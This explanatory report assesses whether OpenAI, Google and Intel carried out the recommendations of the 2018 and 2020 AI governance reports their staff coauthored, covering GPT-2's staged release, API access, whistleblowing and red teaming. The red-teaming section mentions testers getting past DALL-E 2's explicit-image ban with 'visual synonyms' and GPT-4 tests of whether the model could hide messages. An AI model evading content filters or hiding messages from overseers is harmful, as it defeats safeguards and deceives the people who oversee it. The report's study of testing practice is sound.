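# Whether AI labs carried out the recommendations of governance papers their own staff coauthored

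## What the two reports asked for, and which labs helped write them

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company practices that societies use to steer artificial intelligence. Employees of AI companies have written some of the field's literature, often with academics and think-tank researchers. Two long reports of this kind appeared in February 2018 and April 2020. The 2018 report covers how criminals, terrorists and governments could misuse AI, and how to stop them. The 2020 report covers how outsiders could check AI developers' claims about their own systems. Staff at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, helped write both reports. Staff at Google and the chip maker Intel helped write the 2020 report.

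Much of the advice in the two reports is for organisations that build AI, including the authors' own employers. This allows an unusually direct comparison between what people inside a company thought the industry should do and what the company then did. How fair the comparison is depends on exactly what the reports recommended, and on what it means to say a company "coauthored" a paper that a few of its employees signed.

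### The 2018 report

In February 2017 Miles Brundage, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on "bad actor risks" in AI. A year later *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) surveyed the threats the participants had discussed. It covered only deliberate harm from technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and excluded accidents, mass unemployment and careless racing between developers. It sorted the threats into digital security (for example, fraudulent emails that software tailors to each victim), physical security (drone attacks) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and forged video).

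The report has 26 authors, most of them from universities and think tanks. Three worked at OpenAI: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei. OpenAI's name is also on the cover, next to those of the universities of Oxford and Cambridge and two non-profit organisations. The authors made four high-level recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses of AI.
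2. AI researchers and engineers should take seriously that their work is "dual-use", meaning that it can serve both good and harmful ends. They should let the possibility of misuse influence their research priorities, and contact the relevant parties when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The AI community should find best practices in fields with longer experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and import them where they fit.
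4. The AI community should bring more kinds of people into the discussion, such as civil society groups, national security experts, ethicists and the general public.

None of the four recommendations is explicitly addressed to companies. Workshop participants had worried that policymakers who did not understand the technology might regulate it badly, and that researchers might avoid the subject for fear of tarnishing their field. The recommendations to policymakers and researchers were meant to prevent this by getting the two groups to talk. They are a weak standard for judging a company, because almost any lab can say that it takes dual use seriously, and it is hard to think of evidence that would prove it wrong. The request to contact the relevant parties about a foreseeable harm is more testable, because it is possible to check whether a lab did so in a given case.

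Most of the concrete ideas come later, in a list of 18 topics for further research, 17 of which are phrased as questions. Should researchers assess the risks of certain results before publishing them? Could a company let customers use a capability as a service without revealing the technical details of the system behind it? How have whistleblower protections worked in other industries, and could similar protections help against the misuse of AI? Could AI chips include features that prevent copying or make audits easier? The exception is red teaming, a structured attempt to find flaws in a system by thinking and acting as an attacker would. Brundage and colleagues wrote that extensive red teaming "should be a priority of AI developers", especially in critical systems.

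The report deliberately posed questions. It described itself as exploratory and aimed mainly to draw attention to areas for investigation, because highly specific proposals might turn out not to be viable. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, read the recommendations in the same way. Near the end, however, the report was more urgent. It acknowledged many disagreements among its authors but said that people could and should act on the recommendations at once, and the actions it listed included experimenting, where appropriate, with new models of openness. That comes close to turning one of its research questions into advice. It seems fair to say that a lab ignored the report if it never looked into these questions, but not if it looked into one and decided against acting.

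OpenAI's own statement at the time, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), was about as cautious as the report. The post, written by the report's three OpenAI coauthors, mentions red teaming, forecasting and the confidential reporting of vulnerabilities as habits of the computer security community "which we should consider implementing in our own research". Because OpenAI promised only to consider these practices, it could hardly break that promise. The post also lists risk assessment before publication and the sharing of sensitive research with a small trusted group as potential solutions, but doesn't say whether OpenAI would adopt them.

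### The 2020 report

By April 2020 Brundage worked at OpenAI. Ten of the 2018 authors, including Brundage, Avin and Clark, also coauthored the 2020 report, which had a much longer author list. That report also began with a workshop, held in San Francisco in April 2019.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) began by criticising ethics principles. More than 80 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published principles for developing AI. These were not binding, their practical meaning was often unclear, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following them. The paper compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions that support airline safety, rather than the manufacturer's publicity. It said AI had little of this support.

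Their central concept is the verifiable claim, which they defined as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. This is looser than "formal verification" in computer science, which seeks a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property. They had in mind something closer to safety engineering, where the operator of a nuclear plant may have to give a regulator a claim that the plant is safe, evidence for the claim, and an argument connecting the two.

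An appendix lists claims that an AI developer might make, some much easier to check than others. An auditor with access to the records could test a fairly narrow promise, such as following the data protocols that the company has itself specified. But no single body of evidence could settle whether a company had kept a promise as broad as acting in line with society's interests. The report acknowledges in its conclusion that a system's narrow properties are easier to verify, while the public mostly cares about the general ones.

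They gave three reasons for wanting more checkable claims. People whom AI may affect deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers tell them. Users and governments can raise their standards once they can see which developers meet the existing ones. And a developer that cannot verify its competitors' safety claims may cut corners because it fears they are already doing so.

The report sets out ten mechanisms for making claims checkable, each with one recommendation. The authors grouped them into institutions, software and hardware.

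| No. | Mechanism | Addressee | Recommended action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Third-party auditing | A coalition of stakeholders | Create a task force to research ways of conducting and funding audits |
| 2 | Red teaming | Organisations developing AI | Run exercises on their own systems; share best practices and tools |
| 3 | Bias and safety bounties | AI developers | Pilot them |
| 4 | Sharing of AI incidents | AI developers | Share more information, including through collaborative channels |
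| 5 | Audit trails | Standards bodies, working with academia and industry | Develop requirements for safety-critical uses of AI |
| 6 | Interpretability | Organisations developing AI, and funding bodies | Support research, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing |
| 7 | Privacy-preserving machine learning | AI developers | Develop, share and use sets of tools, with performance measured against common standards |
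| 8 | Secure hardware | Industry and academia together | Develop security features for AI chips, or establish best practices for secure hardware |
| 9 | Compute measurement | One or more AI labs | Estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail; report on whether others could do the same |
| 10 | Computing power for academics | Government funding bodies | Substantially increase funding |

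Six of the ten recommendations are addressed to AI developers or labs. They cover red teaming, bounties, incidents, interpretability, privacy tools and compute measurement, and some require much more than others.

Bounties are payments to outsiders who report harmful or unfair behaviour by an AI system, like the rewards software companies pay for reports of security bugs. Developers only had to "pilot" them, so one trial programme would be enough. The red teaming recommendation required more, because a lab had to run the exercises and share what it learned about running them. In their discussion, Brundage and colleagues also thought that red teamers from different companies should form a professional community, but they did not include this in the recommendation.

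The recommendation on incidents, meaning undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm, is that developers should share "more", but the authors gave no baseline. In their explanation they were stricter, and wanted developers to move towards sharing incidents routinely and to publish both their commitment to doing so and their procedures for it.

Interpretability is research into how and why a model produces its outputs. Any lab with a research budget can easily "support" it, so the more demanding condition is that the work should help people assess risks and carry out audits. For privacy-preserving machine learning, a family of methods for training and using models without exposing sensitive data or the models themselves, the verbs matter more. Labs were to develop, share and use tools, so a lab that develops and shares them but does not use them has done two of the three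 things recommended.

The 2020 report's recommendation on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, is a special case because a single lab could have carried it out for the whole industry. That lab would have had to account thoroughly for the computing power used in one project and write up the lessons. The report explicitly does not call for every developer to report its computing power comprehensively. A lab that published nothing on the subject therefore did not go against the report, provided that another lab did the work.

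The recommendations on auditing and secure hardware called for labs to work with other groups. A third-party audit is an independent outside body's check of a developer's claims or practices, using information that isn't public. The authors plainly thought such audits valuable, but nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems, so they recommended a task force to study how audits might work and who would pay, rather than asking labs to submit to them. AI developers, civil society organisations and policymakers were all to take part. On hardware, the authors noted that "secure enclaves", isolated areas of a chip that protect data even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine, existed on general-purpose chips but not on the specialised chips that increasingly ran AI. Adding them would take chip designers such as Intel as well as AI labs.

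The remaining two recommendations are for standards bodies and governments, not AI companies. Standards bodies were to write requirements for audit trails, with industry in a supporting role. Audit trails are traceable logs of the steps in a system's operation, and possibly in its design and testing, comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder. Governments were to help academics get computing power. The report noted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft already had programmes that gave academics computing resources, but considered such programmes unreliable in the long run because their scale would depend on how well the companies were doing.

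### Which labs took part

The 2020 report lists 59 authors. Ten have an OpenAI affiliation: Brundage, Gretchen Krueger, Gillian Hadfield, Cullen O'Keefe, Jack Clark, Amanda Askell, Bianca Martin, Girish Sastry, Elizabeth Barnes and Ariel Herbert-Voss. Jasmine Wang did part of the work while at OpenAI but is listed under two Canadian institutions. Five are from Google: Sara Hooker at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research teams, and Sarah de Haas, Maritza Johnson, Ben Laurie and Alex Ingerman at Google Research. Rosario Cammarota is the only author from Intel.

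OpenAI had a larger part than these numbers alone show, and more reason than any other company to regard the 2020 recommendations as partly its own. Two of the five corresponding authors, Brundage and Krueger, were at OpenAI, and none were at Google or Intel.

Neither report lists an author affiliated with DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014. Three people with a DeepMind affiliation, Victoria Krakovna, Ben Laurie and Jan Leike, did take part in the 2017 workshop, and Brundage and colleagues thanked Leike for comments or conversations on the 2018 report. The name Ben Laurie appears again two years later, under Google Research. But taking part in a workshop is a much weaker connection than authorship, and Brundage and colleagues warned that not every participant endorsed their findings.

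In April 2023 DeepMind and Google's Brain team merged into a single unit, as Google DeepMind (2023) announced. One of the 2020 report's 59 authors belonged to the Brain team. The other four Google authors worked elsewhere in Google Research, which continued under a different head, according to Daily Research News' *Google Merges DeepMind and Brain AI Units* (2023). One author from an absorbed team is a weak basis for holding Google DeepMind to the 2020 report. A 2023 paper on model evaluation is a better basis because DeepMind staff coauthored it.

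Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could not have coauthored either report because it did not exist yet. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to register its shares for sale, names Dario Amodei, one of the 2018 report's three OpenAI authors, as chief executive and co-founder. Jack Clark, who coauthored both reports, is another co-founder, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic therefore has no institutional tie to the reports, though some of their authors helped found it, and its conduct is useful mainly for comparison. If it followed the recommendations and the coauthoring labs did not, or the reverse, that would bear on how well coauthorship predicts whether a lab will do what a report recommends.

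### Recommendations and commitments

Both reports give advice that binds no one, and the people who wrote them had no power to commit their employers. Critics can hold an organisation to a commitment it makes in its own name.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) lists as an author everyone who contributed substantive ideas or work, which could mean reviewing one section. A note on its first page says that being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole report, except for the five corresponding authors. According to an appendix, specialists drafted the parts on subjects they knew and others revised them, and with so many contributors it was difficult to make sure that everyone fully supported everything. Cammarota's name on the list therefore doesn't show that Intel, or even Cammarota, favoured safety bounties. It is safer to infer that Brundage and Krueger did, but that wouldn't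 show that their employer agreed.

When OpenAI announced the 2020 report, it repeated all ten recommendations and added that it "will be looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future". This went further than its employees' signatures because the company was describing its own plans, and it was firmer than the 2018 promise to consider some security practices. But OpenAI did not identify the mechanisms or give a date, and it could look to adopt them without doing so. By the 2020 report's own standard, the statement is barely a verifiable claim. At most, perhaps, it would be false if OpenAI had gone on to adopt no more than two of the ten.

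The report contains no similar commitment by Google or Intel. It says regulation would be necessary to make developers produce evidence for important claims, because a mechanism may exist without anyone using it, and because people who find a claim false may lack the power to do anything about it.

### How to tell whether a lab carried out a recommendation

Companies often do something close to what a paper recommended, so it is easy to give them too much credit. It is also easy to blame a lab for not doing something nobody had asked it to do. Four questions help to avoid both errors.

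How to judge a lab on a recommendation depends on who was asked to act. OpenAI, for example, can't be faulted if government funding for academic computing doesn't increase, because that is up to governments. If a recommendation is addressed to a coalition, it makes sense to ask whether a lab helped set up the coalition or took part in its work.

What a lab has to do to carry out a recommendation depends on the verb. To pilot a bounty, a lab has to try it once. To run red teaming exercises on the systems it develops, it has to continue them as new systems appear. Sharing means giving information to people outside the company, so an internal practice that no outsider hears about doesn't count, however good it is. A lab can research auditing without undergoing an audit, and vice versa.

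To count as carrying out a recommendation, an act must match its wording. A reward for reporting a leak of customers' passwords is a conventional security bounty, whatever its size, because it has nothing to do with biased or unsafe behaviour by a model. A rough figure for the computing power behind a model, though useful, is not an estimate "in great detail".

Whether a lab kept up the work matters more when a recommendation uses a verb that describes a continuing practice, such as "run" or "share". A lab that shared incidents for a year and then stopped has partly carried out the recommendation. Duration matters less for a pilot or a study of one project, which are meant to be temporary, though it is still useful to know whether anything followed.

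The answers lead to one of four verdicts for each lab and recommendation:

- **Carried out:** the lab did what the wording requires, and kept it up where the wording describes a continuing practice.
- **Carried out in part:** the lab did some of what the wording requires, did it for only some of its systems, or stopped.
- **Not carried out:** the lab was among the addressees, and there is no public evidence that it did what the wording requires.
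- **Not addressed to labs:** the recommendation was for someone else, such as a government or a standards body. A lab may still have helped, but it gets neither blame nor full credit.

"Not carried out" is the least certain of these verdicts because it rests on an absence of evidence. A company could have red-teamed a model thoroughly in 2021 and told nobody. This matters little for most of the ten recommendations, because the 2020 report was meant to let outsiders check what developers do, and they can't check work done in secret.

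The 2018 report gives developers one clear instruction, on red teaming, and we can judge whether labs carried it out. It leaves other topics, such as restricted publication and whistleblower protection, as questions. For these, we can establish at most whether labs took up the idea, and it would be unfair to rate a lab that did not as "not carried out".

Each verdict describes the position at the end of 2025, with any change up to December 2026 noted separately. By the end of 2025, the labs had had more than five and a half years to act on the 2020 report and nearly eight to act on the 2018 one, which covered only the next five years. The 2026 changes are separate because some practices began only a few months ago, and it is too early to tell whether they will last.

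## Limiting release and protecting whistleblowers

In 2018 most AI researchers published their findings freely, often with their code. Brundage and colleagues saw clear benefits in this openness, which let researchers build on one another's work, but it also gave criminals and propagandists better tools. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result for security reasons, the way people who find a flaw in important software keep it private until its developers have had a chance to fix it. They also asked whether whistleblower protections could help prevent the misuse of AI. The two subjects are related because when a company keeps a powerful model to itself, outsiders may have to rely on its employees to learn that something is wrong.

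### Alternatives to full openness

The 2018 report discussed three main ways for a lab to be less open.

**Risk assessment before publication** means working out what people could do with a capability if it became widely available, then using that to decide how much to publish. A lab can describe its result vaguely, publish an outline of the code, or release the full code with a trained model and a tutorial. The more it shares, the less skill someone else needs to reproduce the result. The paper gives the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which might be too risky to publish in full because fraudsters could use it.

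**Central access** means that customers send requests to a model on the provider's computers and never hold a copy. The provider can limit how fast they use it and forbid harmful uses in its terms. Brundage and colleagues also warned that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a model by sending it enough queries, and that central access concentrates power in a few companies. Some participants in the 2017 workshop considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

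**Selective sharing** means giving sensitive work only to organisations that meet certain conditions, such as having good security or agreeing to inspections. These organisations study the risks together, and the work is published more widely if they find no harm in doing so. Unlike a central provider's customers, they may hold the code or the model itself.

According to the paper, these measures were unlikely to stop determined attackers, who could steal what they wanted, but could reduce the risk from less capable ones. The paper also warns labs not to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than it requires, for instance "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". It says that anyone who restricts publication should do so openly and give their reasons, so that others can judge them. A lab that withholds a model can therefore be assessed on whether it explained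 why, and whether it withheld more than the explanation justified.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried risk assessment and selective sharing about a year later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release this version because people might use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It gave misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing as examples. It published a technical paper and a version about 8% as large, but withheld the training data and training code.

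Three of the announcement's seven authors, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, had coauthored the 2018 report.

In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It wanted to limit how many organisations could release such a model at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months.

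OpenAI had already adopted what it called "staged release" in May, publishing larger and larger versions with time in between to study the effects. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's original stance.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI did at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | Published a technical paper and code for generating text |
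| May | 355 million | Published a large set of GPT-2's outputs for research; began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published software for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI originally gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.)

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each version, how soon others were likely to build something similar, and whether anyone was already misusing the model. The 2018 report had described this kind of risk assessment before publication. OpenAI also shared the model selectively with research partners. By August it had four: Cornell University was studying whether GPT-2's text could deceive people, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies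 was studying how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon was studying its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how easily software could detect its output.

In the Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had chosen the GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI reported that its detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which it considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

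Other findings favoured release. Readers rated the credibility of text from the largest version of GPT-2 at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so publishing the largest seemed to add little danger. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It later wrote, in a comment to the US government on open model weights, that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to release the full model.

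That absence doesn't tell us much about whether the caution was necessary, because we would expect to see little misuse whether the delay worked or the model was never very dangerous. During most of the nine months, would-be abusers had only the weaker versions unless they could build their own, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

The delay also became less useful as others caught up, and in its last few months it was probably protecting very few people. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Its approach did have some influence. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington explicitly adopted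 similar approaches.

### GPT-3 and paid access

OpenAI turned to central access with its next model, GPT-3. In June 2020 it launched an API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive its reply. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. Access was free during an initial two-month private trial.

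The first of OpenAI's three main reasons for offering an API instead of publishing its models was that selling access would help pay for its work. OpenAI also argued, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that it was safer to begin with access it could change or withdraw because it is hard to predict how people will use a model. It said it would cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or "astroturfing" (faking grassroots support for a cause).

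The safety argument for central access is good, because a lab can't get a model's weights back after publishing them, while a provider can stop serving a customer the same day. Central access also lets a company see some of what its customers are doing, which helps explain how OpenAI can publish regular reports on malicious users. But it only works against misuse that the provider can recognise, and a request for a persuasive email may look the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had listed this problem as an open question.

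The API also served OpenAI's commercial interests by bringing in money and keeping the technology away from competitors. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. The choice of an API doesn't show which motive mattered more, since a company that cared only about safety or only about revenue could have made it. To OpenAI's credit, it stated the commercial reason openly and put it first, in line with the 2018 paper's recommendation that reasons be made public.

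### Second thoughts in 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. According to Fortune (2025), he also admitted that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reduced OpenAI's lead. By April OpenAI was moving back towards open weights. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, told Fortune that this reflected a shift in value from models to the products that companies built with them, and that an open-weight model would let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want to use ChatGPT or the API.

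DeepSeek's success gave OpenAI a commercial reason to publish weights, but it also weakened the safety reason for keeping them private, because an attacker gains less from a model once another developer has published a similar one. OpenAI had used this argument in May 2019 when it released the second version of GPT-2. Altman's remark suggests that competition had a lot to do with OpenAI's change of mind, but doesn't prove it.

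In March 2025 OpenAI reinterpreted its treatment of GPT-2, and Brundage, who had left the company, objected. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes the dispute. In a post on its approach to safety, OpenAI argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, would arrive through continuous progress rather than one sudden leap. The company could therefore release systems, learn from how people used them and improve its safeguards, which it called "iterative deployment". If a sudden leap were coming, developers would have to practise for it by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was how it had treated GPT-2.

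Brundage praised most of the post but rejected this account. Brundage wrote that the release of GPT-2 had been "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. Brundage worried more that if OpenAI treated past caution as a mistake, its staff might need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could delay a release.

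OpenAI's 2019 posts mostly support Brundage's account. In the February announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing the harm people could do with GPT-2 itself, such as sending spam or impersonating others. These concerns don't depend on any theory about general intelligence. The factors it listed in May were equally practical. Brundage is not a neutral source, since he coauthored both the announcement and the 2018 report, but anyone can compare the two accounts with the original posts.

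OpenAI's version also has some support. When the company finished the staged release, after larger models had already appeared, it said it hoped the exercise would help the developers of future powerful models, so the release was partly a rehearsal. But a lab might want to rehearse for gradual progress too. Some people in 2019 also thought the caution was excessive. Nolan recalled that many academics had considered the claims about GPT-2 overblown, and that some suspected a publicity stunt.

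Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a more practical objection to the 2025 post. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from earlier ones. Experience with the old system would then be a poor guide to the risks of the new one, and the case for showing the new system to a small group first would be stronger.

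### Restricted releases in 2026

By 2026 labs had models far more dangerous than GPT-2. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July review of nine AI companies, described systems that their own developers thought too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Its main example was Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

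When a government orders a lab to hold a model back, we can't tell whether the lab would have done so voluntarily. Anthropic's decision in the autumn is better evidence. On 30 November Amodei, now its chief executive, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (those at the leading edge of AI). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei as saying the pause would last until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks harmful uses. The company had found that the classifiers did not meet the standard it thought more capable models needed. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

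Several news reports confused the pause on general release with another decision announced the same day, to delay pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purposes of the delay were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted it. The delay affects when a model will exist, whereas the pause affects who may use a model that Anthropic already has. Only the pause fits the 2018 paper's discussion of openness.

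The pause is voluntary, and Anthropic has not promised to pause again. In July the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous thresholds, some citing what competitors might do. The reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse this change. Anthropic then paused releases anyway, which counts in its favour, but customers and governments can't plan on another pause.

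### Safety or commercial interest?

A lab that withholds a model usually has some commercial reason to do so, so it would be too strict to count only decisions that cost it money. The 2018 paper objected to secrecy beyond what the risk of misuse required, not to companies profiting from caution. We can often judge whether a lab met that standard by looking at how much it withheld and whether it explained itself, without knowing what its executives privately wanted.

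The release of GPT-2 meets this standard well. OpenAI had no API to sell in 2019, shared the larger versions with outside researchers, and eventually released everything to the public except the training data and training code.

Publicity is the remaining commercial explanation, and some critics alleged it at the time, but it didn't require giving four research institutions the unreleased model to study.

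It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed the recommendations with GPT-3. OpenAI explained its reasons for limiting access, but the need to prevent misuse does not by itself justify keeping a model from every outside researcher, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had noted that central access also shuts out well-intentioned people. The licence to Microsoft also differs from the selective sharing that paper described, because it was a commercial deal and not an arrangement for studying risks.

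Anthropic's pause has a more obvious cost, since the company can't sell general access to a model it hasn't released. Amodei (2026), who disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But Amodei also argued that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, which pushes other companies to copy them. If so, caution can make up for the revenue it loses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, particularly as the essay covered many subjects, but it suggests that the cost didn't alarm investors.

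OpenAI **carried out** the 2018 report's advice to experiment with new models of openness. It had tried all three alternatives by the middle of 2020, and its later return towards open weights doesn't change the verdict, because the advice was only to experiment. For Google and Intel, the fairest verdict is **not addressed to labs**, because their staff coauthored only the 2020 report, which makes no recommendation about restricting releases. Anthropic, included only for comparison, also did what the 2018 report suggested, although its pause is too recent to know how long it will last.

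### Whistleblowing

The 2018 report raised whistleblower protection only as a question, so the verdict for every lab is **not addressed to labs**. One can still ask whether the labs took up the idea.

In 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, resigned and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Nolan's 2025 article, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had never given it the promised 20% of the company's computing power. Without their help, an outsider would have struggled to check whether OpenAI had kept that promise. These complaints were about neglected safety work rather than criminals misusing a model, so they go beyond the 2018 recommendations, but the same protections could cover both kinds of complaint.

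The Future of Life Institute gave whistleblowing a lot of weight in its 2026 index. It assessed how much of each company's whistleblowing policy was public, how good the policy was, and how the company had treated people who raised concerns. Of the 34 questions in its company survey, 16 were about whistleblowing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the survey. The index covered nine companies and did not include Intel.

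The reviewers gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-minus for governance and accountability, the part of the index that includes whistleblowing. These grades are a rough guide to whistleblower protection, because they also reflect each company's legal structure and mission. The reviewers told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy, but their main recommendations to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic included nothing similar. This suggests they saw a more basic gap at the Chinese companies, but it doesn't show that employees at the other three can safely speak out.

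The reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but faulted the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company) and for suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee who reads the policy may feel free to report a danger, then find that a contract signed on joining or leaving makes it risky to discuss that danger in public.

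## Red teaming, inside and outside the labs

Red teaming is meant to find dangers that nobody has noticed yet, which whistleblowers therefore cannot report. It is also the only practice that both reports clearly recommended to AI developers.

### What the reports asked for

The 2018 wording is stronger. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to prioritize "extensive use of red teaming to discover and fix potential security vulnerabilities" and safety problems. They also gave red teaming as their example of a practice that the AI field should adopt from computer security. But they softened the request slightly by listing it among measures to research first and then implement "as appropriate".

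Two years later, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI developers "should run red teaming exercises to explore risks" in their own systems and share "best practices and tools" for this work. The new wording omits "extensive" and any mention of fixing the flaws, but adds the request to share. Neither report specifies how many testers a lab needs or how long they should have.

Neither report requires outside red teamers. The 2020 report focused mostly on in-house teams, because AI systems differ so much that a company with enough money benefits from having its own specialists. It also noted that people who hadn't built a system might find it easier to think like an attacker. The cross-company community it proposed as an experiment could spread the cost and spot attacks that worked on many systems. But if all its members tested in the same way, they might miss the same flaws and create a false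 sense of security. A lab that uses only its own staff therefore satisfies the recommendation, and bringing in outsiders goes beyond it.

Red teaming differs from benchmarks, audits and bounties. A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, which makes the scores comparable but covers only problems that its designers thought of. A red teamer changes tactics depending on how the model responds. *STAR* (2024), a paper on methods for red teaming language models, distinguishes red teaming from ordinary use by the tester's intent to make the model misbehave. An auditor could check the quality of a company's red teaming, and a bounty is open to people the company hasn't chosen.

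OpenAI has used the term "red teaming" loosely. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) took its definition word for word from the 2020 report, including the phrase about adopting "an attacker's mindset and methods", which is good evidence that the people testing GPT-4 had the earlier paper in mind. But in a footnote OpenAI acknowledged that it also applied the term to stress tests and tests of unusual cases, and said it was working on clearer terminology to avoid "false assurances". Later OpenAI told the US government's standards institute that red teaming was "a structured process for probing AI systems and products", a definition that *STAR* credits to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This definition doesn't mention an attacker, so almost any organised search for harmful behaviour qualifies, and it is safer to look at what the testers did than to rely on the term.

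### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI relied on its own staff before it brought in outside red teamers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's first external red teaming to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI had carried out only preliminary risk assessments for the earlier launches of GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes computer code. Three later campaigns show roughly how the practice grew.

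| Model | Outside testers | Period | Fields or risks covered | A documented result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2 (images) | 23 | From February 2022, before release | Included sexually explicit images | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release |
| GPT-4 (text) | More than 50 | Recruited from August 2022; release in March 2023 | 13 fields, including chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare | New tests of whether the model could hide messages |
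| GPT-4o (text, images and speech) | More than 100 | Early March to late June 2024 | Included impersonation, bias, private information and scientific abilities | Software that stops the model speaking in a user's voice |

The figure for DALL-E 2 comes from a press article archived by the AI Incident Database. The testers found they could get round the ban on explicit images with "visual synonyms", words for permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI closed this gap before releasing the system. According to the same article, an attempt to filter out one kind of harmful image also made DALL-E 2 produce fewer images of women in general.

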